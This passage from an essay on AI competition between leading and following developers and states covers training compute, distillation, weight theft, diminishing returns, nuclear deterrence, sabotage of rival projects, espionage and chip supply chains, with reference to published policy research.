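Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that the closed model Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Six months later, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher after 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eighty-sixth as many. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but GPT-4, from 2023, also took more than three times as many operations as Kimi K2.5 and scored 22 points lower.

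Followers may save some of this effort through distillation, which means asking a leader's model a large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. This works only with models that the leader lets customers use and questions that those models will answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in hacking. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for cyberattacks, which leaves a follower with fewer answers to copy.

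Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, gets all of its abilities as soon as they load the weights onto suitable chips. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The Soviet Union, by contrast, took four years to turn a stolen design into a bomb, and it needed mines and reactors to do so.

A rival that steals the leader's model still needs enough chips to run many copies and to do the experiments that improve it. If the rival improved its copy half as fast as the leader improved the original, it would be six months behind again after a year.

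Cheap models make up for part of this shortage. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1 million would buy about 12,000 attempts with Opus 4.6 or 840,000 with V4-Pro. But extra attempts are useful only if some succeed, and V4-Pro usually got less far than an Anthropic model from seven months earlier that was not the best of its time.

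### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little computing power will eventually build models nearly as good as the leaders', because each increase in computing power improves a model less than the last. They expect this even if the leaders' computing power grows exponentially faster.

This illustration uses invented numbers. Two developers start with the same model, whose avoidable error in predicting text is 1. Multiplying computing power by 100 halves this error. With each new generation, the leader multiplies its computing power by 100 and the follower by 10.

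| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's error | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Follower's error | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

By the tenth generation, the leader uses ten billion times as much computing power as the follower and gains very little from it. But the gap widens for the first two generations, and no real developer could pay for the last few. So a leader might do a lot with its advantage before it faded.

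A small difference in error rate can also make a large difference on a long task. A model that makes a mistake once in 500 steps has about a 14 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, compared with about 37 per cent for a model that makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think that differences in prediction error reflect differences in useful ability. But their model assumes that developers keep training AI to predict the same kind of text, so a leader that found a better way to train might escape the diminishing returns.

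*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to the computing power that developers use to run models. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers. With ten attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving the problem, so a follower with enough computing power for ten attempts is not far behind a leader with enough for a hundred. But the leader can still use its extra chips to do more work, despite the diminishing returns on each task. It could make ten attempts at each of ten problems and solve about nine of them while the follower solved one.

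### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies also do much of the work on AI, and software is harder to detect than a reactor. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The review covers only works that examined nuclear history closely and drew recommendations from it, so it cannot show how many researchers think the comparison is useless.

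Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. If they are right, a follower in AI is unlikely to accept an agreement that would make the leader's advantage permanent.

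Followers may also find it harder to tell how far ahead the leader is. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but the Modern War Institute doubts that any instrument will reveal when a rival's AI becomes superintelligent. It also notes that Hiroshima changed world politics at once, while electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. If AI also spread slowly, followers would have more time to respond, even if the leader's AI were much better.

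### Nuclear retaliation

Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could overpower everyone else, including nuclear-armed states. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes another fear, that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, allowing the leader to destroy them before they fired.

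The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He points out that a successful first strike would require thousands of things to go right at once, and that nobody could rehearse it. If the follower has 100 hidden launchers and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the leader has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one survives.

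The follower could also make the attack harder. Fearon suggests that it could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use missiles that change course unpredictably. If the leader's missile defences became nearly perfect, the follower could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's country in advance. The Modern War Institute adds that AI may help those who hide weapons as much as those who look for them, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

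These measures take time, and Fearon accepts that AI might weaken a country's existing forces before the country could improve them. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks this is unlikely. His argument is more convincing against a technological leader whose AI gives it better sensors and missiles than against one whose AI can do almost anything.

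Nuclear weapons also protect a follower only against some threats. Fearon cites North Korea, whose population is 2 per cent of China's but whose weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Those weapons have not stopped its neighbours from growing much richer. If a dispute did not threaten the follower's survival, the leader might doubt that the follower would risk a nuclear war. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a government could not sensibly use them against an AI company in one of its own cities.

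### Sabotage of the leading project

A follower might instead try to damage the leader's AI project. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whose proposal Hatz discusses, think rival powers could deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine expect that the leader will eventually be able to stop every other country's AI programme by force. A follower would have to act before then, and it might not know when its time was running out.

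Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains why the leader's project would be hard to protect. An attacker could target laboratories, data centres, power stations, chip factories or researchers, so guarding only some of them might achieve little. Guarding them all would be expensive and might slow the leader's research.

Small attacks are hard to trace, and so hard to deter by threatening retaliation, but they would probably only delay a large project. Missile strikes could do more damage, but the leader would know who had launched them and might go to war. A follower may also have reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first, and then to copy the results and try to make better use of them. In that case, sabotage would interrupt the research that China's spies were trying to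 copy.

Leaders might still order an attack because they wrongly believed a rival was about to become invincible. Fearon thinks states with secure nuclear forces have no need to take such risks. Mueller puts more emphasis on what leaders believe, since even a false belief could start a war.

### Theft of the leader's work

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a stolen model could be badly out of date within months. Aschenbrenner thinks a leader only a few months ahead could have AI far beyond human ability while its rivals' AI is still roughly at human level. The leader might also use its better AI to find and fix the weaknesses that spies exploit.

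The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, expects theft to continue and argues that important AI ideas would leak fast enough for rivals to stay close behind, even with security as strict as the Manhattan Project's. Rendall and colleagues cite other writers who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. But by most estimates, Soviet spies shortened the American atomic monopoly by only a year or two. If a few months can be decisive, leaks at that speed would be too slow to constrain the leader, though computer files are much easier to steal and use than plans for a bomb.

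AI could make spying easier as well. Fearon expects advances in breaking into computer systems to come with advances in defending them, so he is unsure which side would benefit once both had the technology. A leader that had it alone could use it to protect its own secrets and steal the follower's.

How much a follower needs to steal depends on how powerful the leader would become. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers. If the winner could not, the losers could resist together and might catch up later.

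### Dependence on foreign chip factories

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands. Several proposals that Hatz reviews compare chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, because a state that controlled the supply could influence who built powerful AI. One of them, "Chips for Peace", would have member states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to non-members.

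In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, AI could overcome a shortage of chips or energy by helping to design faster chips and speed up their production. Fearon replies that a brilliant design still needs factories, working production methods and thousands of small decisions by people who may disagree. AI might help with many of those decisions, but a leader that lost its foreign suppliers would probably have to wait years for new factories.

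The target of a ban on new chips could keep using the chips it already had. If AI could improve its own software without more hardware, the ban might come too late, as such restrictions usually did in RAND's simulations.

A developer of open-weight models cannot impose such a ban, because it does not control the factories. Taiwan and the Netherlands could, but both depend on the United States for much of their security. So far the United States has used chip controls to hold back China, its main follower in AI.
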